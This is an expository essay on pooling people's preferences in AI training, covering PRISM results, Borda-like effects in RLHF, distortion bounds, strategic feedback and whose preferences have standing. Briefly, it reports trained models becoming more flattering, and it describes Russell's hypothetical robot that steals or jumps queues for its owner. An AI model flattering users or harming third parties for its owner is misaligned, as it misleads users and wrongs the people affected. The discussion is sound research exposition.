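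Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether people have stable preferences before trying to represent their disagreements. In another dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. But the inconsistent raters also tended to see less harm, so removing them removes many of the more permissive opinions. The filter would also keep someone who rated every request 100, because they would look perfectly consistent.

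### What people ask for in their own words

The PRISM survey also asked participants to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed all 1,500 descriptions. One researcher marked which values from a list of about fifty each person mentioned, and whether the person wanted them, rejected them or had mixed feelings.

Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49 per cent of the descriptions, and nobody rejected it. Friendliness and care came next at 23 per cent, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22 per cent each.

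Low percentages are poor evidence that people want different things, because participants wrote descriptions averaging only 40 words and mentioned whatever came to mind first. For example, 22 per cent asked for politeness and only four people objected to it. Many of the others may have taken it for granted.

Values that some people requested and others rejected are better evidence of disagreement. The clearest case is whether an AI should seem human, which 131 people wanted, 76 rejected and 22 had mixed feelings about. One person wanted to feel as if they were talking to a real person, while another found the idea "very creepy". On safety restrictions, 106 people were in favour, 38 were against and 18 had mixed feelings. Only about 5 per cent of the whole sample objected to human-likeness and under 3 per cent to restrictions, though more might have objected if the researchers had asked them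 directly.

The agreement on truthfulness is also weaker than it looks. Most people who asked for it only used words such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who explained what they meant differed. Some wanted the AI to collect information from all sides and let them draw the conclusion. Others wanted reliable sources and expert consensus, or peer-reviewed findings. A few wanted it to report unpopular views without what they saw as censorship.

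On a disputed medical question, a chatbot could give one person the expert consensus and another a dissenting view. Each might call their answer truthful, but the two answers would contradict each other about the same medicine. Separate answers can accommodate people's different ideas of what "truthful" means, but not their disagreement about whom to believe.

Some disagreements disappear once people can state conditions. One participant wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". A chatbot that followed this rule could also suit someone who wanted a warmer tone and was willing to ask for it. People can't express such a condition by choosing between two answers.

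The exact percentages are uncertain because the coding required a lot of judgement. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the descriptions, and agreement with the first was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The two had interpreted some categories differently, including friendliness and customisation. The first researcher had also seen a language model's coding before finishing their own. Truthfulness is far enough ahead that it probably does rank first, but small differences between the other values mean little.

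People who ask for truthful answers don't always choose them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the participant had chosen the answer with the most mistakes, possibly because they could not recognize them.

### What people reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what PRISM participants said in the survey with how they rated answers. It uses 29,347 opening answers rated by 1,396 people. Several models answered each message, so the paper could compare the same person's ratings of different answers to the same question.

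Longer answers got higher ratings, by 5.6 points out of 100 for each standard deviation in length (roughly a typical difference between answers to the same message). The survey had asked people about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, but not about length. People's priorities among these qualities were only weakly related to the features they rewarded in answers. For example, the researchers used the number of figures and names in an answer as a rough sign of how factual and informative it was. People who gave factuality a high priority did not clearly reward this feature more than others did.

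Counting names and figures is a crude way to measure factuality, so this result does not prove that people misunderstand their own preferences. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or safe each model was, people tended to reward models strong on the qualities they had said they cared about. Specific requests were also informative, since people who had asked in written feedback for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations.

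The researchers then tested whether personal information helped to predict which of two answers someone would rate higher. They tested each method on conversations they had held back, where a pooled model was right for 65.8 per cent of pairs. They tried adding survey answers, demographic details, past ratings and written feedback. Feedback from the person's other conversations helped most, raising accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Demographic details made the predictions worse. Switching to a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 percentage points.

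Chen and colleagues found that people differ in what they want from AI. On one scale, people gave length an average weight of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of people prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers.

The researchers could not reliably tell which people had which preferences. Most participants had six conversations or fewer, and nobody had more than seven. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated their preferences from each half, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that such short histories would give unreliable estimates even if people differed twice as much as the researchers had estimated. The small gain in accuracy shows how little six conversations reveal about a person, but it does not show that people want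 nearly the same things.

### Do people prefer a model fitted to them?

A more direct test is to give people a personalised model and see whether they choose it. For Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, 530 of the original participants came back in September 2025, nearly two years after they had given their ratings. Each of them talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. All four were versions of Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. Participants first saw one answer from each model and picked their favourite:

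| Model | What it used | Share of first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | Further training on PRISM ratings, with separate adjustments learned for each participant | 31.8% |
| Pooled | Further training on everyone's PRISM ratings together | 28.5% |
| Generic | Meta's ordinary training only | 22.0% |
| Prompted | A written description of the participant, added to its instructions | 17.7% |

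If people had chosen at random, they would have picked each model 25 per cent of the time. The pooled model beat the generic one by 6.5 percentage points, and the personalised model beat the pooled one by a further 3.3. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the gap between the personalised and pooled models was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.054). After longer conversations, participants rated the personalised model about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one.

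The two trained models had learned, in part, to write longer answers than the generic model. Each extra 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by about 1.6. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model lost more of its lead over the generic model than the personalised model did. The trained models were also more flattering, and participants preferred that too. Many people may like long, flattering answers, but the researchers warn that satisfying this preference could be bad for people in the long run.

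The returning participants also reread the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and 92 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Nearly half of the participants edited their descriptions, mostly in small ways. Over the same period, the share who used AI every day had risen from 5 to 32 per cent. These results suggest that people's broad wishes are fairly stable, although it is easier to agree with an old description than to come up with the same wishes again.

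Their judgements of particular conversations were less stable. Participants both rated and ranked the four conversations in each trial, and they picked the same favourite both ways only 69 per cent of the time. Some of the apparent disagreement between people must therefore come from inconsistency in each person's own judgements.

### How far the evidence supports pooling

These results are a good argument for pooling people's preferences about the style of chat answers. Participants preferred a model trained on ratings from people in dozens of countries to the generic one, and fitting it to each individual added little. We would expect this if Russell is right that people's preferences have much in common. A company with only a few conversations from each user would probably gain more from improving its pooled model than from personalising it.

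But a pooled model can adapt to people without being told who they are. Different people tend to ask different questions, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may have learned which answers suit which kinds of question. That possibility makes its success weaker evidence that people who ask the same question want the same answer.

Longer histories might also reveal more. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 128,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how much people's preferences for accuracy, length, tables and other features vary. They then simulated a service that collects answers from ten models and shows the user the most suitable one.

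The researchers compared this service with one that always used the model with the best average. Users would prefer this service's pick 54 per cent of the time if it knew only the question, and 65 per cent of the time if it also knew each user's tastes. Learning those tastes from 40 past choices would provide 58 per cent of the extra benefit, measured by utility.

These gains are much larger than those Chen and colleagues found, but they come from a statistical model of how people choose. No real person compared the answers that the simulated service picked. The figures show how much personal information could help if the model describes people accurately.

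The models in PRISM-X may also have been too weak to make good use of information about users. The personalised and pooled models had only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the prompted model had either 8 or 70 billion. Kirk and colleagues accept that written descriptions of users probably work better with the most advanced models. In the simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, telling Google's more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro about a user's tastes improved its answers 68 per cent of the time.

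People's differences can also stay hidden when the available answers are too similar. If none of the four answers to a grieving person mentions faith, a religious user and a secular one may choose the same answer and appear to agree. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers selected to reflect different values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Most people were near the middle, but in every country a substantial number clearly leaned one way or another.

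The researchers also put the same questions to 21 language models. In English, nearly all of the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people. Some of the spread among participants is probably due to chance, since each person's position rested on at most about 14 choices. Even so, the models covered a much narrower range than the people.

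PRISM has this problem too. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge choose the more traditional of PRISM's original answers, then trained models on those choices. The models barely became more traditional because the original answers were too alike. Training worked much better when the team replaced the original answers with deliberately varied ones. More conversations per person would also help. The dataset the team later published has a median of 26 per annotator.

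Even a better dataset of this kind would reveal little about conflicts over shared outcomes. In all of these studies, people judged answers written for a single reader, so no participant had to live with another's choice. Kirk and colleagues noted in 2024 that irreconcilable preferences matter more when a system serves a group than when it serves one person.

A company could relax safety restrictions for the 38 people who objected to them and keep them for the 106 who wanted them. This would satisfy anyone who only wanted to avoid upsetting material in their own conversations, but not those who worried about what other people might do with the answers.

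## What happens when many people's choices are fitted as one person's

A company that gives everyone the same chatbot needs one way of answering, however much its users disagree. Ordinary RLHF finds one by pooling everyone's choices and fitting them as if one person had made them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user". Perhaps no real user has these preferences, and a chatbot trained to satisfy them can serve real users badly.

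### A majority with weak preferences

Suppose a chatbot can give two answers to a question, A and B, and these are the answers' utilities to its users:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of users | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

Most users slightly prefer A, but the rest find A useless. If we can compare utilities between people, B is almost twice as good on average.

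The engineers see only choices. Suppose b, the reliability of people's choices in the Bradley–Terry model, is 50. Users in the majority then choose A 99.3 per cent of the time and users in the minority almost never do, so A wins 59.6 per cent of all comparisons. The pooled model gives A the higher score, and a chatbot trained to maximise that score gives A to everyone.

With b fixed at 50, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is only 0.008, which would represent a user who barely prefers A. No user has that preference, since the majority's gap is 0.1 in favour of A and the minority's is 1 in favour of B.

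Now suppose users choose less reliably, and b is 10. Users in the majority choose A only 73 per cent of the time, because they find the two answers almost equally good. The minority still chooses B nearly every time. B now wins 56.1 per cent of comparisons, so the pooled model gives it the higher score. A gets the higher score only when b is above about 16.

Noisier choices lead to a better result here because they carry information about how strongly people feel. If everyone always chose the answer they liked more, a user who slightly preferred A would produce the same data as one who strongly preferred it. When people sometimes choose the answer they like less, those with weak preferences do so more often.

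The shape of the Bradley–Terry curve explains when this information survives pooling. For small values of b, the chance of choosing x over y is close to a straight line:

1/2 + (b/4)(u(x) − u(y))

Averaging this over many people gives a win rate that depends only on the average gap in utility, so the option with the higher average utility wins more often. For larger b, the curve flattens at both ends because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. A user whose preference is ten times as strong then has much less than ten times the effect on the win rate. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that when utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, pooled training recovers an average of people's preferences that gives less weight to people with stronger preferences.

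Very noisy choices are a problem too, because they make B's lead hard to detect. If b were 0.1, B would win 50.8 per cent of the time, and the engineers would need about 14,000 comparisons before its lead was twice the standard error.

### A third answer can change the winner

Now suppose there are three answers and 100 people. Fifty-five people rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. Each person compares every pair once and always follows their ranking:

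| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| B | 45 | – | 100 | 145 |
| C | 45 | 0 | – | 45 |

A beats each of its rivals head to head, but the pooled model gives B the highest score because B has the most wins. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. All three answers face the same competition, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

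The totals match, but the individual results do not:

| Comparison | People's choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |

More data would not correct these errors. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot generally represent a mixture of several.

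The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by their wins across all pairwise comparisons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that engineers who pool people's choices apply this rule, whether or not they intend to. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices ranks the options exactly as the Borda count does if engineers sample all pairs equally often and have unlimited data.

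B is a reasonable winner, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 45 people rank A last. But if the engineers remove C from the comparisons, A beats B by 55 to 45. Everyone thinks C is worse than B, so a sensible chatbot would never give C as its answer. Including C still changes which answer the chatbot gives.

The winner also depends on how often C appears. Suppose engineers draw both answers in each comparison at random, with A and B equally likely to be drawn. A gets the highest score if C makes up less than 10 per cent of the draws, and B does if C makes up more.

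Shirali and colleagues looked for this kind of sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and other respondents favoured each possible reply, then calculated the Borda ranking. For 20 per cent of the questions, they could change the ranking by changing how often each reply came up for comparison. The top reply changed for 136 questions, or about 9 per cent. They worked from estimated utilities and didn't test a trained chatbot, but their results show that the problem can arise with preferences estimated from real survey data.

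The Borda count can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three groups of equal size who want summaries of different lengths. The first group gives a long summary a utility of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second gives the short one 4, the medium one 1 and the long one 0. The third gives the medium one 1 and the others 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, and the medium one averages 1. But with b at 1, the medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so the Borda count ranks it first.

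The same paper shows that switching to direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not avoid the Borda count. DPO is a popular method that adjusts the language model to people's choices without first fitting a separate reward model. With enough data, it still raises and lowers the probabilities of answers in the order of their Borda counts.

### Contradicting a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher Borda count. Real reward models can still rank such a pair in the wrong order, because they calculate an answer's score from its features instead of storing a separate score for every answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) sets out a proof of this by Ge and colleagues.

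A simplified version uses three answers that differ in detail and warmth. The first has 3 units of detail and 2 of warmth, the second has 2 of each, and the third has 1 of each. Sixty people value detail and warmth equally. Forty people want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. In every comparison, the more detailed answer wins 60 to 40. If the reward model is a weighted sum of the two features, the best fit puts a positive weight on detail and none on warmth.

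Suppose an engineer removes 0.01 units of detail from the third answer and adds 0.02 units of warmth. The sixty like the change because they gain more warmth than they lose detail, and the forty like it because there is less detail. But the model gives the new version a lower score. When Rawat simulated a fuller version with six options, the pooled model made this kind of mistake in every run once it had enough data. Large neural networks can represent much more than a weighted sum of two features, so this proof does not show how often they make the same mistake.

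### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues trace these failures to "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples include who is choosing, what instructions they were following, and passing influences on their judgement.

They illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises American high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled feedback therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This spares most users a small inconvenience but could leave poorer students unaware of how they might pay for college. If the reward model had each user's income, it could learn that the information is valuable to low-income users.

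The paper proposes distributional preference learning to detect such cases. The model learns a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. It predicts that people will choose answer x over answer y as often as a random draw from x's spread exceeds a random draw from y's. A wide spread is a sign that hidden context strongly affects how people judge the answer.

In 2023, the researchers tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer for some pairs and the more harmless one for others. The models did not receive the criterion used for each pair, but the spreads of scores were wider, relative to the differences between answers, when the researchers trained on both kinds of judgement together than on either kind alone.

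The researchers then judged each answer by the low end of its spread of scores, so an answer had to do well on both standards. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher 13 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an ordinary pooled model. Its accuracy in recognising helpful answers to harmless questions was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the pooled model. The test only scored existing answers, so it did not show how a chatbot trained on the cautious scores would behave.

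A separate spread for each answer also leaves out who likes what. Suppose two friends are choosing restaurants for two evenings. Ana loves the Thai and Indian restaurants and hates the Italian one, while Ben has the opposite tastes. All three restaurants have the same spread of scores, because one friend loves each and the other hates it. The spreads therefore don't show that Thai followed by Indian would please Ana on both evenings and Ben on neither, while Thai followed by Italian would please each of them once. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) identified this limitation and proposed learning a set of complete reward models, each fitted to a different group of compatible choices.

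### How much average utility pooling can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always work out from anonymous comparisons which option has the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues measured how much average utility a method can lose as a result, using a quantity called distortion. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that any single policy could achieve by the average utility that the method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all populations, and the best possible distortion is 1. In the example with the 60 per cent majority, the ratio is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9, when b is 50.

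Average utility is a disputed standard, though its defenders often cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Gölz and colleagues call it a minimal requirement, because a policy with a high average can still be unfair to some people. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with that person's own utilities.

If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

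(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

even with an unlimited number of people. For large values of b, this is about b/2.

The proof uses a population in which different utilities produce identical data. Take b = 10 and 100 possible answers, one of which is special. About 32 per cent of people give the special answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The other 68 per cent give the special answer 0 and the rest 0.1. The minority's strong preference exactly offsets the majority's weak one, so every answer wins half of its comparisons against every other. The special answer has an average utility of 0.32, while each of the others has 0.07. Nothing in the data distinguishes the special answer, so any choice based on the data is a guess, and will usually be an answer with less than a quarter of the special answer's average utility. If we make the majority's preference weaker and adjust the sizes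 of the groups to keep every comparison even, the ratio between the two averages approaches the bound of 5.

If people make several comparisons each, a method could perhaps use patterns in each person's choices to find the special answer. But the same bound still applies to RLHF and many other methods, because they give little or no weight to an option that loses head to head against every other option. With a slight change to the example, the special answer loses to every other option.

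For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues found that distortion is always worse than this minimum. When b is large, it is at least about b, and it is never more than the square of the minimum:

| b | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

A value of 4.6 means that someone choosing between the best and worst possible options would pick the worst option 1 per cent of the time.

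These figures for RLHF assume that training can make the chatbot give any answer. In practice, engineers keep the trained model close to the original so it doesn't exploit errors in the reward model. With this restriction, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with b.

A version of their example shows how this can happen. Suppose b is 10 and there are three answers, X, Y and Z. Almost everyone gives X a utility of 0.1, Y 0 and Z 1, but two people in every 10,000 give Y 1 and both X and Z 0. Z appears in the comparisons so often that people hardly ever compare X with Y. Both nearly always lose to Z, but Y wins slightly more often than X because a few people strongly prefer it, so Y gets a higher score. This does no harm if the chatbot can answer Z. But if the original model almost never produces Z, and training has to keep the chatbot close to that model, the choice is effectively between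 X and Y. Training then favours Y, although X's average utility is about 500 times as high.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without the restriction. It treats training as a game between two players rather than giving each answer a score. Each player chooses an answer, or a lottery that draws one, and a randomly selected person picks the answer they like more. The method looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The resulting policy wins at least half the time, on average over people, against any other policy the rules allow.

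For the three housemates whose preferences for pizza toppings formed a cycle, Nash learning would choose each topping a third of the time. In the example where 55 people rank A first and 45 rank it last, Nash learning would always choose A, whether or not C was available.

It has a better guarantee than RLHF because its policy must not lose in a direct comparison with the best policy. The winner of a Borda count only has to do well on average against the other options, so it may lose to the best one.

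Nash learning still depends on how many people choose each answer. In the example with the 60 per cent majority, A wins 59.6 per cent of comparisons when b is 50, so Nash learning chooses A, as RLHF does, and gets the same average utility of 0.36.

### Linking choices to the people who made them

Knowing more about who made which choice can reduce the loss. Shirali and colleagues show that it helps just to know that the same person made two of the choices. From such pairs, engineers can estimate how much people's preferences vary and partly correct for the flattening of the Bradley–Terry curve.

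With still more information, they can recover the answer with the highest average utility. Suppose a panel includes every type of user in the right proportions, and each member compares A with B. If the panel is unanimous, the odds that it chose A rather than B are

exp(b × the sum of members' utility gaps)

The members choose independently, so their individual odds multiply, which adds up each member's gap in utility between the two answers. Engineers can therefore learn which answer has the higher average utility by keeping only the unanimous panels.

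But panels may rarely agree. If a panel has three users from the 60 per cent majority and two from the minority, the chance that it is unanimous is about 2 per cent when b is 10, and the unanimous choice is nearly always B. When b is 50, the chance is about 3 in 10 million. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, a broad class of methods that train the language model directly on such data can reliably find the best policy only by discarding every disagreement. They suggest fitting a separate reward model to each type of user and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but requires more resources.

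### Strategic feedback

Everyone so far has chosen honestly, but the Borda count gives people a reason to lie. In the example with three answers, the 55 people who like A most could help it win by pretending to like B least. If all 55 report the ranking A, C, B, A has 110 wins, C has 100 and B has 90. A would still overtake B if only 36 of them did this.

The other 45 prefer C to A, so they could retaliate by reporting the ranking C, B, A. C would then have 145 wins, A 110 and B 45. The chatbot would answer C, although all 100 people prefer B to C.

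A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two methods designed for people with diverse preferences lack this property. With one, a single dishonest person can ruin the result for everyone else by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody really cares about.

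Making the method strategyproof can greatly reduce average utility. By a classic theorem in voting theory, a strategyproof rule must follow one fixed person's preferences, consider only two fixed options, or choose at random among rules of these kinds. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to prove that with k people, any strategyproof version of RLHF can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility.

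They get around this by adding assumptions and slightly weakening the goal. Their method estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. In the shared thermostat example, the housemates want 18, 20 and 22 degrees. If the heating follows the average, the one who wants 22 can get it by asking for 28. The median stays at 20 whether that housemate asks for 22 or 28. The method leaves people only a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each person provides more data. It requires that training can adjust each feature independently, which may not be possible with real answers.

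*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also recommends replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that choose an option whenever it beats every rival head to head.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that pooled RLHF can itself be strategyproof. They study a system that always chooses between two answers and picks each about as often as people did in the training data. On average, this has the same effect as asking a random person each time. If people's choices are perfectly reliable, someone who lies about a pair only makes the system pick their less preferred answer more often.

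Misreporting worked with A, B and C because the chatbot always gave the answer with the highest score, so a few lies could switch it entirely from one answer to another. The incentive to lie therefore depends on how engineers use the scores as well as how they fit them. Choosing answers at random also changes the average utility. In the example with the 60 per cent majority and b at 50, a chatbot that gave A 59.6 per cent of the time and B otherwise would average about 0.50, compared with 0.36 for always giving A and 0.70 for always giving B.

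Whoever assigns the questions can change what a pooled model learns, even when everyone gives honest feedback. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tends to judge health answers unsafe, and Bob, who tends to judge political answers unsafe. If Alice reviews the health answers and Bob the political ones, the model will learn to treat more answers as unsafe than if they swap, even though each person does the same amount of work either way.

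The researchers ran four tests with recorded judgements about the safety of chatbot responses, two with judgements from 104 people and two with judgements from 144. They kept the same number of judgements from each person and the same demographic mix for each response, but used people's past judgements to decide who would review which responses. In one test, the share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose by 63 percentage points. In the other three, it rose by between 5 and 9 points, and one of those increases could have been due to chance.

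### Worst cases and ordinary ones

A distortion of 5 means that some possible population would lose four fifths of the achievable average utility, not that real populations do. The examples behind the bounds need a small group with very strong preferences, a large group with weak preferences in the opposite direction, and sometimes an unusual choice of comparisons. The bounds are most useful for comparing methods, because a low bound limits the loss even when we know little about the population.

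Losses are much smaller in the available experiments. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and other ratings to measure utility directly. For each group, it divided the average utility under the best single policy for that group by the average utility the group received. For the worst-off group, this ratio was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under the paper's own method, which could serve different coffees to different groups. The paper also proves that, under its method, a group's ratio approaches 1 when nearly all of its members share a favourite.

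Pooling did fairly well when Shirali and colleagues simulated users who wanted conversations of different lengths. The pooled reward model ranked pairs of answers the same way as the users' true average preference in 89.6 per cent of cases, compared with 93.9 per cent for a model trained on unanimous choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that choosing a random person to decide can lose almost all of the achievable average utility. They then tested this method on people's choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, resolving trolley problems and ranking chatbot answers. In all four, it lost only a limited share of that utility. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what mattered but differed on how much each thing mattered. They disagreed more about the chatbot answers. For those, both pooled RLHF and the policy with the highest average utility left some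 people worse off than if the system had chosen at random.

Engineers can easily miss such losses if they test a chatbot by asking people which answer they prefer. In the example with the 60 per cent majority and b at 50, A would win that test with 59.6 per cent of the vote, even though its average utility is about half of B's. Arena's public ranking of language models has the same problem, since it comes from a pooled Bradley–Terry fit, as Gölz and colleagues note. A test that asks people how much they like each answer is more likely to detect the loss. PRISM-X collected both kinds of judgement, and its pooled model was only slightly behind the personalised one on each.

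## Whose wants count: owners, users and everyone else affected

A pooled reward model reflects the preferences of the people who compared the answers. If a company trains a chatbot on choices by 200 contractors, the people who later use it and the people its answers affect have no say unless they were among the 200. A better rule for combining the choices wouldn't change this, because somebody still has to decide whose choices to include.

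### Standing

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) separates three decisions that designers face when they want an AI to follow the views of a whole society: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum writes about ethical views, but the same decisions arise with preferences of any kind.

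Baum's main example is a self-driving car. Driving fast saves the passengers time, while driving slowly saves energy, which is better for almost everyone else. The car's programming can change its energy use per mile by 13 per cent, according to a study Baum cites. If the car learns from the settings its passengers choose, only they have standing, so it may well drive faster than other people would like.

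The car's speed can also depend on how the car measures preferences, even if only one person's preferences count. An environmentalist who likes driving fast will seem to want speed if the car observes her driving, and efficiency if it gives her a questionnaire.

Baum argues that designers can't avoid deciding who has standing (whose views count) by leaving the question to the AI, because the AI would have to consult somebody, and the designers would already have decided whom. Democracies face the same problem when they vote on who may vote. In the United States, women gained the vote only after men had voted to give it to them. If designers instead give the AI a fixed moral view, the people who choose that view become the only ones with standing.

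### One flat and two applicants

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI system to choose between two applicants for a flat. Priya has a high income and could easily find somewhere else. Sam once missed a rent payment, and he needs to live near the hospital where his mother is a patient. The flat is worth 2 units of utility to Priya and 10 to Sam. Choosing Priya over Sam would give the agency 3 more units and the landlord 4 more, because she is less likely to fall behind on the rent.

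Sam also has a dog. The tenant downstairs would lose 2 units from its barking. The dog would gain 3, because without the flat Sam would have to give it to a shelter.

The system knows all these utilities and adds them up with equal weights:

| Whose preferences count | Value of choosing Priya | Value of choosing Sam |
|---|---|---|
| The agency and the landlord | 7 | 0 |
| Those two and both applicants | 9 | 10 |
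| Those four and the tenant downstairs | 9 | 8 |
| Those five and the dog | 9 | 11 |

The choice changes three times, although the utilities and the rule for combining them stay the same.

The agency bought the system and the landlord pays the agency, and both lose money if the tenant stops paying. This is a good reason to count their preferences, but not to ignore everyone else's.

The user is the employee who reads the system's recommendations, and what the employee wants may differ from what the agency wants. An employee who wants to clear the day's applications by five o'clock may accept whichever recommendations are quickest to process. If the system learns from those decisions, it will also learn to help the employee finish on time. But an employee who has met Sam may care more about treating him fairly than the agency does.

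The developers and the annotators paid to label data have no stake in who gets the flat, but their preferences can still influence the choice through the default settings and the training data. Baum notes that AI developers are disproportionately men from certain backgrounds. Annotators could claim to speak for the public, as in Coyne's third role, but only if someone had recruited them to represent it.

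Priya and Sam may never use the system, but they have a lot at stake. Baum traces the case for including people like them to the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, as in the American slogan "no taxation without representation". It is hard to know how many people to include, because Sam's mother also has a stake in the decision, and so do people who never applied because they had heard the agency turns down anyone with a missed payment.

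Future people have little at stake in one letting, but if the same software screened tenants across a whole country for decades, it would affect where many children not yet born grew up. Baum argues that a system will probably neglect future people unless its designers give them standing from the start, because people tend to value future events less than present ones. But if future people counted equally, they could outweigh the living in any decision that affected both, because Earth may remain habitable for a few billion years and they could vastly outnumber the living.

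Living children are an easier case, although about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Baum thinks excluding them may matter little if their parents have standing, since parents already do much to promote their children's interests.

Baum considers robots that manage livestock. Robots that learned only from people could continue the cruelty of factory farming, or worsen it by replacing farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals. Robots that also learned from the animals might treat them better, and in an extreme case might conclude that the animals should go free. But animals can't say what they want, so designers would have to make large assumptions about what their behaviour or brain activity reveals. The dog's 3 units in the table are a guess of this kind.

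Baum also considers giving standing to AI systems. Anyone who can copy such a system could make enough copies to outvote all humans. People can also manipulate which humans belong to a society. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of a 2024 paper by Baum, gives fertility policy and genocide as ways to change whose values a machine would find. A letting agency could do this in a much milder way by advertising flats only where it expects to find the applicants it prefers.

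### The loyal robot and the altruistic robot

The simplest rule is that a machine should serve whoever owns it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell considers a robot, Robbie, that pays attention only to the preferences of its owner, Harriet, who cares nothing for other people. Robbie might steal from online bank accounts for her. Russell argues that making Harriet legally responsible for everything Robbie does would not solve the problem, because Robbie would then take care to steal undetected.

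Even if the law could prevent every crime, Robbie would find legal ways to benefit Harriet at other people's expense, such as pushing in at the checkout. People mostly don't exploit these opportunities, either because they have some moral sense or because they aren't clever enough to find them. Russell thinks such behaviour would become intolerable if machines did it on a large scale.

At the other extreme, Robbie could give everyone's preferences equal weight. It would then leave Harriet to cook her own dinner whenever it could do more good for someone in greater need. Nobody would buy a robot like that, so nobody would build one, and it would help no one. Russell concludes that Robbie needs some special loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to how much she paid for it. Society might also compensate her when it wants Robbie to help other people.

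The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the book in *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020) and raised two objections. One is that Russell's compromise brings back the problem it was meant to solve, because any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her.

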